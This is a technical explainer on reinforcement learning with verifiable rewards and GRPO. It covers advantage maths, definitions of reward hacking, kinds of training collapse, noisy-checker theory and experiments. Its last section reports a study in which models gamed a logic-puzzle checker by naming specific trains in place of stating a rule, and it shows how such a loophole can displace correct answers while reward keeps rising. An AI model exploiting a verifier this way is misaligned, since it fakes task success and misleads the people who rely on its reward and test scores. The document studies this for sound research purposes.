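# Proxy optimisation and training collapse in reinforcement learning from verifiable and group-relative rewards

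## How group-relative training works and what collapse can mean

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. For example, the program may compare the final number in the model's answer to a mathematics question with an answer key, or run tests on code the model has written. Answers that pass usually earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, and training makes the passing answers more probable. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open family of language models, introduced the name. It used such checks in place of a reward model, a second network that learns from human preferences to predict how much people would like an answer. RLVR is now the usual way to make reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer.

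The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A response is one complete answer, including its reasoning. The verifier determines the reward and can be a program, an answer key, or sometimes another model.

In each round of training, the training software takes a batch of prompts and samples several responses to each from the policy. The verifier scores every response. A formula turns the scores into a signed weight for each response, called its advantage, and the optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The next round samples from the updated policy. Because the policy learns from its own responses rather than from supplied worked solutions, a scoring error affects both the current update and which responses are scored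 in the next round.

### Scoring a response against its group

The most common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how well a response will score, then compares the response's actual score with that prediction. GRPO drops the extra network and compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. The DeepSeek team sampled 64 responses per question and scored them with a learned reward model, so GRPO was not originally tied to automatic checking of answers. According to Cameron R. Wolfe's *GRPO++*, a guide to the method's practical problems, GRPO became popular through its use in training the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

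For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. Take eight responses of which two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct response gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Two large pushes up balance six small pushes down. Every token of a response carries the same advantage, which means that a slip in the third line of a correct solution receives as much encouragement as the step that solved the problem.

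The standard deviation of 0.433 comes from dividing the sum of squared deviations by eight, which treats the responses as a whole population. Software that divides by seven instead gets 0.463, and advantages of +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026), which proposes an alternative to GRPO's clipping, lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate. The formula in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a tiny constant to keep the standard deviation from being zero when all the responses score alike. Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

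With rewards of 0 and 1 the standard deviation does more than rescale. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that it sets the size of the update. If k of the G responses are correct, the update for that prompt is

σ(s̄₊ − s̄₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G,

where s̄₊ is the average direction in parameter space that would make the correct responses more probable, s̄₋ is the same for the wrong ones, and σ is the group's standard deviation. An even split gives σ = 0.5, two correct in eight gives 0.433, and one in eight gives 0.331.

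In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) objected to dividing by the standard deviation because, they argued, it gives extra weight to questions the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), only subtracts the mean, so the advantages in the example become +0.75 and −0.25. Their argument is consistent with Bay and Yearick's identity, by which near-unanimous groups move the model least. The division narrows the gap between these groups and evenly split ones, because the update scales with σ under GRPO and with σ² under Dr. GRPO. For the same contrast between right and wrong responses, GRPO moves the model 1.5 times as far for an evenly split group as for a group with one correct response in eight, while Dr. GRPO moves it 2.3 times as far.

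This may not be a fault. In a simulated run over 6,000 prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

### The objective the optimiser follows

The advantages enter a longer formula, the surrogate objective, which is what the optimiser actually climbs. For each prompt and its group, GRPO maximises

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ { min[ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ] − β Dᵢₜ }

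on average over prompts. Here oᵢ is the i-th response, |oᵢ| its length in tokens, and t a position within it. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability that the current policy gives to the token at that position, divided by the probability under the older copy of the policy that wrote the response. The clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, for some small ε that the developer picks. Dᵢₜ measures distance from a fixed reference model, usually the one training started from, and β sets how much that distance costs.

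Clipping comes from PPO and is meant to keep a single batch from changing the policy too much. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the older policy gave a token a probability of 0.10. If the token belongs to a correct response, raising its probability improves the objective until it reaches 0.12, after which the objective is flat and the token contributes no gradient. If it belongs to a wrong response, lowering its probability improves the objective until it reaches 0.08. Clipping applies only in these directions. If a token in a wrong response has become more probable than before, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the penalty grows with the ratio without limit. At a ratio of 10, for example, an advantage of −0.58 contributes −5.8 to the objective.

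On the first update after sampling, every ratio should be exactly 1, so the clip has no effect. The clip matters when the optimiser takes several steps on one batch, or when there is a training-inference mismatch, where the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them compute different probabilities for the same token.

The distance in the last term is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It differs from entropy, which measures how spread out a single distribution is. If a policy chooses between two tokens with equal probability, its entropy is 0.69 (in natural-log units). If training shifts the probabilities to 99% and 1%, the entropy drops to 0.06 and the KL divergence from the starting point rises to 0.64. If training then swaps the two probabilities, the entropy stays at 0.06, but the KL divergence from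 the 99-to-1 policy is 4.5. A policy can therefore change a lot without its entropy falling. GRPO estimates the divergence token by token as q − log q − 1, where q is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise.

Many developers of reasoning models set β to zero, which removes the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues argue that a learned reward model is accurate only near the text it was trained on, so the policy must be kept close to that text, whereas a rule-based verifier applies the same rule everywhere. Wolfe adds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it began. Both arguments are sound if the verifier scores correctly whatever the policy comes to write, but they weaken as the verifier becomes less accurate.

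GRPO also divides each response's contribution to the objective by its length, |oᵢ|. If two wrong responses each have an advantage of −0.58, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, the longer one is penalised a tenth as much per token. Among correct responses, shorter ones are reinforced more strongly per token. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, which also removes the length division. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after reward growth had slowed, while Dr. GRPO kept length in check and made wrong answers much shorter. They found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although the PPO objective as they write it has no such term. This division may have caused some of the growth in response length that researchers had read as a sign of deeper reasoning.

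### How a proxy stops working

A proxy reward is a reward that stands in for something else. Goodhart's law is the general warning about proxies: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart's own version, written about monetary policy, was that statistical regularities break down once an authority uses them for control. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the law with exams, where scores track what students know until the incentive to score well is strong enough to make cheating attractive.

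Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the warning into a definition. Write J₁(π) for the average proxy reward of a policy π and J₂(π) for its average true reward. For a language model, as Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) spell out in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, these are averages over prompts and over the responses that the policy samples. The two reward functions form a hackable pair, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ with

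J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans houses. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but rewards the robot only for the attic. If the robot cleans only the bedroom and kitchen, it earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. Switching to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward to 1 but lowers the true reward to 1, so this pair of reward functions is hackable. If the owner had rewarded both the attic and the bedroom, leaving out only the kitchen, no such reversal would be possible, because the kitchen is worth no more than either rewarded room.

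Such safe omissions are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over any set of policies that includes all the slight variations of at least one member, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. Almost any proxy worth using is therefore hackable. They also make clear that this is a weak result, since it shows that a harmful change of policy exists but not whether training will ever make it.

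Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the standard too strict to be useful and define hacking relative to a base policy. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's level. If a model's true accuracy climbs from 40% to 70% and then falls to 55% while its reward keeps rising, the fall is a reversal of the kind Skalse and colleagues describe. Laidlaw and colleagues wouldn't count it as hacking, because the model still beats its starting point. It does fit the plain sense of reward hacking, which is a rise in proxy reward accompanied by a fall in what the designers wanted it to measure.

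Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why true return can rise and then fall when a policy is trained on a proxy reward. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. The achievable sets of frequencies form a polytope, a convex solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and the further a policy lies in that direction, the higher its return. From a starting point inside the polytope, training moves straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises true return if the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is under 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face, it has to continue along that face in a direction that still increases proxy return, but this may lower true return. The path turns again at further faces, so the risk is greater with more optimisation or a larger angle.

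An example with three kinds of response shows how the true reward can rise and then fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. Suppose that sound answers have a true reward of 1 and pass the verifier 80% of the time, answers tailored to the verifier have a true reward of 0.2 and always pass, and failures have a true reward of 0 and never pass. A policy that starts with a third of each has a true reward of 0.40 and a proxy reward of 0.60. Steepest ascent on the proxy moves probability from failures to both other kinds, and the true reward reaches 0.56 when no failures are left. After that, the proxy reward can rise only if tailored answers replace sound ones. Once they have replaced them all, the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0.20.

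Karwowski and colleagues tested this in grid worlds, random environments and decision trees, and found that true return dropped in 19.3% of experiments. Those environments are tiny compared with a language model, so the percentage does not carry over, but curves of the same shape are well known from training against learned reward models. In the three-response example, the optimiser works perfectly and settles on the best policy for the reward it has, so the account does not involve a malfunction.

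### Two places where training can go astray

Accuracy can fall because the reward doesn't match the wanted outcome, or because the surrogate objective doesn't match the reward. If a perfect verifier would fix the problem, the reward is at fault. If the problem would persist with a perfect verifier but disappear under exact ascent on expected reward, the surrogate is at fault.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), defines the gap between outcome and reward as the true value of a response minus its proxy reward. Under GRPO, part of that gap is harmless, because adding the same amount to every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. The damage comes from differences in the gap within a group, especially when a worse response scores at least as high as a better one. The survey attributes RLVR's weakness to how little the verifier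 examines. If it checks only the final answer, a valid derivation and a lucky guess with invented working both earn 1. In the earlier group of eight, if the verifier mistakenly passes one wrong response, three responses score 1 and each receives an advantage of +1.29. This is a quarter less than the two correct solutions would have received without the mistake.

The surrogate differs from the reward even when every score is right, partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick, crediting earlier work by Thrampoulidis and colleagues, note that with large groups GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √p on each prompt instead of p, the policy's success rate. An extra percentage point on a question the policy solves 5% of the time then counts 2.3 times as much as one on a question it solves half the time. Because 2 arcsin √p still rises with p, this distortion changes how much each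 question counts but cannot by itself favour wrong answers. The length division, the clip and inaccurate token probabilities add other distortions. Inaccurate probabilities can be much more harmful because they enter the ratio ρ, which multiplies everything else.

### Four events that go by the name of collapse

Papers on RLVR use "collapse" for at least four different events, each visible on a different curve that engineers monitor during training.

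Correctness collapse is a large and lasting fall in true accuracy. Accuracy on held-out questions is a better way to detect it than the training reward, which may rise throughout. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book of lessons from training runs on one or a few GPUs, includes a chart that matches symptoms to first checks. For "reward up, eval down", the chart lists checking the components of the reward and auditing the model's behaviour. Held-out questions help only if something more trustworthy than the training verifier marks them. If the same verifier marks both sets, an exploit that works on new questions will raise both the training reward and the held-out score.

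In entropy collapse, the policy concentrates its probability on very few continuations and stops exploring. The average entropy of its next-token distribution falls towards zero. Some decline is a normal part of learning, because a model becomes more certain of the next step as it learns, and there is no agreed level at which a healthy decline becomes a collapse. Wolfe advises keeping entropy within a range, because very high entropy can mean that the policy is producing gibberish.

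Signal loss occurs when most groups have equal rewards, so that advantages and their gradients vanish. The share of groups with zero standard deviation rises, and engineers can tell from the average reward whether those groups are all right or all wrong. If the policy solves a question with probability p, all G answers in a group receive the same reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is under 1% at p = 0.5 and 66% at p = 0.05. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to measured solve rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection and estimated that 44% of groups would have equal rewards. Much of the sampling can therefore be wasted even in an ordinary run, and signal loss occurs when the share of equal-reward groups grows until few others remain.

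Optimisation breakdown happens when gradients, probabilities or mismatch grow out of control and wreck the model, however good the reward is. The size of the gradient, the largest probability ratio in a batch and the KL divergence jump, sometimes within a few steps. *Tulu 3* reports a mild form at a higher learning rate, where the KL divergence could explode early in the run and average scores dropped.

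These events have separate causes, so any of them can occur alone. A policy can learn an answer format that the verifier wrongly accepts, which lowers true accuracy while the wording stays varied, the groups still have mixed scores and the gradients stay small. A policy can also write nearly the same correct solution every time, with entropy close to zero and accuracy intact. If eight different attempts at a question that is too hard all fail, their identical scores remove the training signal even though entropy is high. The ratio can explode even when the verifier is flawless.

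These kinds of collapse can also lead to one another. Near-identical responses tend to get identical scores, so entropy collapse often causes signal loss. A successful exploit can cause it too. Once the policy has found a response that the verifier always passes, all eight responses in a group come to score 1, the advantages vanish, and nothing in the reward moves the policy away from the exploit. Reward is then near its maximum and the gradients are stable. A policy that had solved every training question without an exploit would produce the same curves, so only an independent check of the answers could distinguish the two.

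## A code checker that makes random mistakes

In coding tasks the verifier is usually a set of unit tests, which run the program on sample inputs. A wrong program can pass if no test covers the case it gets wrong, and a correct program can fail if a test is faulty. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) asked whether such mistakes only slow learning or can also change where it ends up.

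A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that pass, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct responses that pass. The difference between them is Youden's index, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests:

J = TPR − FPR.

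A perfect checker has J = 1. A checker that decides by coin toss or passes everything has J = 0, because it doesn't distinguish correct responses from wrong ones. If J is negative, wrong responses are more likely to pass than correct ones.

### From error rates to a drift in accuracy

For a single prompt, let p be the probability that the policy's response is wrong, so accuracy is 1 − p. The policy sets p through an unbounded score z, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The derivative of the log-probability with respect to z is 1 − p for a wrong response and −p for a correct one.

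GRPO multiplies these rates by the advantages. Write A_bad and A_good for the average advantage of a wrong and a correct response. Wrong responses turn up with probability p and correct ones with probability 1 − p, so on average z moves at the rate

dz/dt = η [p(1 − p) A_bad − (1 − p)p A_good] = −η p(1 − p)(A_good − A_bad),

where η is the learning rate and t counts updates. Since p changes by p(1 − p) per unit of z, it follows that

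dp/dt = −η p²(1 − p)² (A_good − A_bad).

The checker's errors enter through the advantages. The average reward is q = TPR(1 − p) + FPR·p, which simplifies to TPR − Jp, and a reward of 0 or 1 with that average has standard deviation σ = √(q(1 − q)). Correct responses earn TPR on average, so A_good = (TPR − q)/σ = Jp/σ. Wrong ones earn FPR, so A_bad = (FPR − q)/σ = −J(1 − p)/σ. The gap between the two is J/σ, and therefore

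dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)².

Everything on the right except J is positive whenever p lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is above zero, p shrinks towards 0 and the policy learns. If J is zero, p has no systematic trend and changes only through random sampling. If J is below zero, p grows towards 1 and training destroys whatever ability the policy had. Rad and colleagues call the switch at J = 0 a phase transition.

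At p = 0.5, the factor p²(1 − p)² is 0.0625. A perfect checker has σ = 0.5, so J/σ = 2 and the drift is −0.125η. A checker that passes 90% of correct responses and 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.6 and σ = 0.49, so the drift is −0.077η. The policy still improves, but at about three-fifths of the speed it would with a perfect checker. A checker that passes 40% of correct responses and 60% of wrong ones has J = −0.2 and σ = 0.5, so the drift is +0.025η and wrong responses slowly take over.

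The equation describes the average over many random groups and applies to small learning steps, where clipping has no first-order effect. Rad and colleagues extend it to several ways of being right or wrong, which they call reasoning modes. This multiplies the drift by a positive factor that depends on how concentrated the modes are, so its sign doesn't change. Among the correct modes, the one that starts out most common crowds out the rest, even if the checker is perfect.

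When J is positive, p ends at 0 however noisy the checker is, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". They estimate that a checker with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. That estimate understates how much false negatives slow training once the policy is nearly always right. At p = 0.01, the checker with rates of 90% and 30% moves the policy about five times more slowly than a perfect checker, compared with 1.6 times at p = 0.5. Under a perfect checker, the rewards become almost uniform as errors disappear, and dividing by their small standard deviation, σ, amplifies the effect of the few errors left. False negatives keep the rewards varied, which prevents this amplification. This is consistent with Rad and colleagues' own limits, in which the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives but only 1/t with them.

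The equation also predicts no improvement on a prompt that the policy never solves (p = 1). The drift is zero there under any checker, because training has no correct responses to reinforce.

### Flipping the results of Python tests

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems and 594 validation problems, each with its own test suite, and treated the suite's result as correct. They corrupted these results with random errors, independently for each program. At a false-positive rate of 0.2, for example, each failing program had a 20% chance of earning a reward of 1 anyway. They trained the model using GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty for 1,410 steps, or two passes through the data, and ran each setting with five different random seeds.

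Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt (pass@1). The averages after training were as follows.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Pass@1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
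| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The directions of the changes match the theory. At J = −0.1, the model solves an average of about one problem out of 594, a clear correctness collapse. The gain at J = 0 is three or four problems. Rad and colleagues plot the learning curves with 95% confidence bands across runs but report no spread for the final averages, so the smaller differences deserve some caution. J = 0 also doesn't guarantee a flat curve. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes far larger gains from random rewards in another Qwen model.

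The observed speeds match the equation less well. At any given p, the gap J/σ for the checker with J = −0.1 is at most about a tenth the size of the gap for a perfect checker. Yet over the same number of steps, accuracy fell by 12.6 points with the bad checker and rose by only 8.0 with the perfect one. Breaking a working program may be easier than learning to write one, and the equation doesn't account for that difference. Rad and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which is that a deteriorating policy may write longer responses that overrun the length limit, and their software gives cut-off responses a reward of zero. The checker would then make errors that depend on what the policy writes, in addition to its random errors.

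The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to the late-stage speeds, but those are higher for the checker without false negatives, which did worse. The early-stage σ explains the result better. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, J/σ is 1.56 for the checker that only rejects good programs and 0.68 for the one that only accepts bad ones, so the policy should learn more than twice as fast with the first. When most responses are wrong, undeserved rewards from false positives outnumber the few real successes. According to the equation, learning is faster with the second checker once the policy is right more than half the time.

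That reversal may help explain a conflicting result. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the "rate, not fate" prediction on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. It found that false negatives did more damage than false positives. The equation would predict this if the larger model already solved most of the problems, but the reversal would be a poor explanation for a 0.5-billion-parameter model that starts out mostly wrong.

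### Does extra training close the gap?

After 1,410 steps, the noisy runs were still below the clean one, and Rad and colleagues take no position on where the curves would end. The GSM8K study found that the gap persisted even with much more computation, which brought sharply diminishing returns. But the extra computation went into sampling more responses per prompt, which, according to the equation, reduces the variation in the average update without making it larger. Training for more steps would test more directly whether the gap eventually closes.

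Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models for up to 500 steps on sums of decimal numbers, again with randomly flipped rewards. When the verifier rejected half of all correct answers, Qwen3-1.7B finished at 84.1%, close to the 85.6% it reached with a clean verifier. OLMo3-7B finished at 80.0%, compared with 93.5% with a clean verifier. J was 0.5 for both models, so J alone does not determine how much accuracy a model loses to verifier errors in a fixed number of training steps.

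A KL penalty changes the endpoint even in theory, because p settles where the pull towards the starting model balances the drift from the reward. Suppose the starting model is wrong half the time and β is a tenth of η. Solving Rad and colleagues' balance equation in its simplest two-class form gives a final accuracy of about 93% with a perfect checker, 86% with the checker that has J = 0.6, and 30% with the one that has J = −0.2. The penalty prevents total collapse when J is negative, but it also lets noise lower the final accuracy when J is positive. Gupta and Joshi use the same reasoning to reconcile the theory with experiments in which random flips lowered scores by up to 30.7 points under a KL penalty and a fixed budget.

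Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, had already analysed the case of an exact reward with a KL penalty. Let s be the probability of success on a prompt, and suppose that in each round the optimiser finds the best possible policy for the objective without clipping. Mroueh's solution is easiest to read in odds, s/(1 − s):

odds after round n = starting odds × exp( 1 / (β √(s(1 − s) + ε)) ),

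where s on the right is the success rate after the previous round and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The exponential is always greater than 1, so any success rate at which the process settles is higher than the starting model's. Mroueh calls this success amplification. With β = 1 and a starting rate of 20%, success jumps to 75%, drops back to 72% and settles near 68%.

The success rate may not converge. With β = 5, a success rate that starts at 0.1% jumps to about 35% in one round and falls to 0.15% in the next. Rare successes have very large advantages, which push the policy far from its starting point. Once success is common, the advantages shrink and the penalty pulls the policy back. Mroueh gives a lower limit on β for each fixed point, and a policy that starts close enough to that point will converge if β is above the limit.

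In Mroueh's experiment, training raised the share of GSM8K test questions that a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters solved from 21% to 37.5%. At his β of 0.1, the formula predicts near-certain success on any question that the model solves even once in a thousand attempts. The trained model fell well short of that, which Mroueh attributes to computational and statistical errors. Questions that the model never solved at the start barely improved, as expected from both his analysis and that of Rad and colleagues.

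Mroueh's proof works for any fixed rule that scores responses 0 or 1, even if the rule is wrong. Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. This does no harm in Rad and colleagues' model when J is above zero, because the pass rate, TPR − Jp, can rise only if p, the share of wrong answers, falls. That result depends on how the model assumes errors occur.

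### What the coin flips leave out

Both analyses treat each prompt as a separate problem, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. A reversed question has J = −1, so according to the equation, training on that question alone would drive its accuracy to zero. Yet accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of test problems, rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without reversals. What the model learned from the other 60% evidently outweighed the damage, since errors can cancel across a batch. Training can still collapse, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B with only 30% of questions reversed, where the average J is 0.4.

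Real errors also cluster by prompt. In one set of measurements that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model acting as verifier rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Suppose a checker rejects every correct response on 40% of prompts and makes no other mistakes. On those prompts every response scores 0, so J is 0 and no amount of training on them helps. If correct responses are equally common on all prompts, J is still 0.6 overall, which would suggest only a modest delay.

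Errors also tend to cluster within groups. Xin, in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), compared the variation in error rates between groups with the variation within them. Gupta and Joshi report the resulting correlation as 0.53 for groups of eight, though differences in prompt difficulty may account for part of it. Clustered errors can be less harmful than independent ones. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), found that flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is probably because reversing a whole group leaves its standard deviation unchanged, whereas scattered flips add variation that shrinks every advantage. For a prompt that the policy gets wrong 90% of the time, a 10% flip rate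 leaves 80% of the clean drift if whole groups flip and 62% if individual responses do.

A more serious problem is the assumption that all wrong answers share one false-positive rate, and that this rate stays fixed. Both parts hold when the checker's mistakes are coin flips, because nothing in a wrong program makes a lucky flip more likely. Training therefore cannot favour the programs that get one. A real checker's mistakes usually depend on the response, so some kinds of wrong answer pass much more often than others.

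The checker in the earlier example passes 90% of correct responses and 30% of wrong ones, and the policy is right half the time. In a variant of that example, wrong responses are either ordinary errors, which make up 40% of all responses and pass one time in eight, or special errors, which make up the other 10% and always pass. The overall false-positive rate is still 30%, and J is still 0.6. But the average advantage is now +0.61 for a correct response, −0.97 for an ordinary error and +0.82 for a special error, so training reinforces special errors more than correct responses.

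As ordinary errors become rarer, the special kind makes up more of the remaining wrong answers, so the false-positive rate rises even though the checker hasn't changed. When the special kind reaches 89% of wrong answers, J drops to zero. If no ordinary errors remain, J is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and the only way to earn more reward is to replace correct answers with special wrong answers. J measured before training would have been 0.6, which would not have predicted this decline.

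Rad and colleagues allow for changing error rates by reading their equation as the direction of learning at each moment. Even that reading requires all wrong answers to pass at the same rate. Suppose 20% of responses are correct and pass 90% of the time, 40% are one particular wrong answer that always passes, and the other 40% are many different wrong answers that never pass. J is then 0.4. But in the version with several reasoning modes, a mode's score changes in proportion to both its probability and its advantage, so the wrong answer that always passes gains score faster than the correct one. The correct answer's score rises by less than the probability-weighted average across all modes, so its probability falls even though J is well above zero.

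## A checker with a loophole

A loophole is a kind of wrong answer that a checker reliably accepts. It is most dangerous when the policy can learn a single exploit that works on many prompts. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found such a loophole in a benchmark of logic puzzles and tested whether training would teach a model to use it.

### Listing the examples instead of finding the rule

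Each puzzle in the SLR-Bench benchmark describes some trains and their cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a minimal logical rule that separates the two groups. If train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. The checker applies the answer to the trains in the puzzle and accepts it if every label is correct. An answer that just states that train 0 is eastbound also gives the correct labels, so it passes without containing any rule.

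Helff and colleagues detect these shortcuts by checking each answer twice. They rename every train and car for the second check but keep their colours, lengths and other attributes. A rule about red cars still works, but a statement about train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second. The test uses only the final answer, so it also works on commercial models whose developers keep the weights and reasoning private.

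Each model had one attempt at each of 1,000 puzzles, with 250 puzzles in each of four difficulty tiers. In these selected results, accuracy is the share of answers that passed the stricter check.

| Model | Accuracy, hardest tier | Shortcuts, hardest tier (of 250) | Shortcuts, all tiers (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
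| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

The lenient check would have given GPT-5 nano about 77% on the hardest tier, well above GPT-5's 50%. About 90% of the shortcuts came from the two harder tiers, where the models were least able to find a real rule.

Some shortcuts were plain lists. Others were written as rules but named particular cars, joined by "or". Helff and colleagues think the second kind may be a sign that training rewards concealment. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for a rule, so the model wrote its list in that form.

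Helff and colleagues also conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. None of the eight models trained without it produced any, but neither did Olmo 3 32B or its 7-billion-parameter version, which were both trained with it. They also had to presume how OpenAI's models were trained. The comparison between the two larger Olmo models is more informative, because Olmo 3.1 had more RLVR in the same set-up. It produced 13 shortcuts and Olmo 3 produced none, though 13 is still only 1.3% of the puzzles.

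Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the lenient check and the other by the strict check. In the lenient run, both scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the lenient score kept rising while the strict score levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points on a scale that goes up to 10. In the strict run, the gap stayed near zero.

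The strict score levelled off but did not fall, so this was not a correctness collapse. Shortcuts seem to have replaced failed answers more than correct ones, which fits with the shortcuts being concentrated in the harder puzzles. The reward rose until the end, so the optimisation also appears to have stayed stable, although Helff and colleagues report no gradient or entropy measurements. With only one run per checker, it is hard to say how reliably the gap would appear, or at what step.

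The stricter check closes this loophole with little extra work, but it leaves a related one open. A model could describe each eastbound train by its full combination of colours and lengths and join the descriptions with "or". This answer would still pass after the renaming, even though it contains no general rule. It would take more work to write than a list of names, which may be enough to make the real rule the easier option.

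### How a rare loophole can take over

Answers that exploit a loophole can come to dominate even if they are rare at the start. Suppose a checker accepts correct answers 90% of the time, ordinary errors 10% of the time, and loophole answers always. The policy starts with 50% correct answers, 49% ordinary errors and 1% loophole answers. In this example, an amount of optimisation k multiplies each share by exp(k × acceptance rate), and the results are then rescaled to add up to 100%.

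At k = 5, the three weights are 0.5 × e^4.5 = 45.0, 0.49 × e^0.5 = 0.81 and 0.01 × e^5 = 1.48. Correct answers make up 45.0 of the 47.3 total, or 95%.

| k | Correct | Ordinary errors | Loophole | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.51 |
| 5 | 95% | 2% | 3% | 0.89 |
| 20 | 87% | 0% | 13% | 0.91 |
| 40 | 48% | 0% | 52% | 0.95 |
| 60 | 11% | 0% | 89% | 0.99 |

Early optimisation mostly removes ordinary errors, which raises the share of correct answers far more than the share of loophole answers. Correctness peaks at about 96% near k = 6.6, where Youden's index falls to zero. After that, loophole answers displace correct ones. Between k = 5 and k = 60, the reward rises by only 0.10 while correctness falls by 84 percentage points. An engineer watching the reward would see a fast rise followed by a long, slow improvement, as in many successful runs.

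This illustration does not simulate GRPO. The exponential weighting gives the policy that maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty with β = 1/k, so a larger k corresponds to a weaker penalty. Actual gradient steps depend on how often the policy writes each kind of answer. If each kind had its own adjustable score, the score for correct answers would at first rise about 40 times as fast as the score for loophole answers, because the policy writes so few loophole answers. A rare loophole could then stay rare for a long time.

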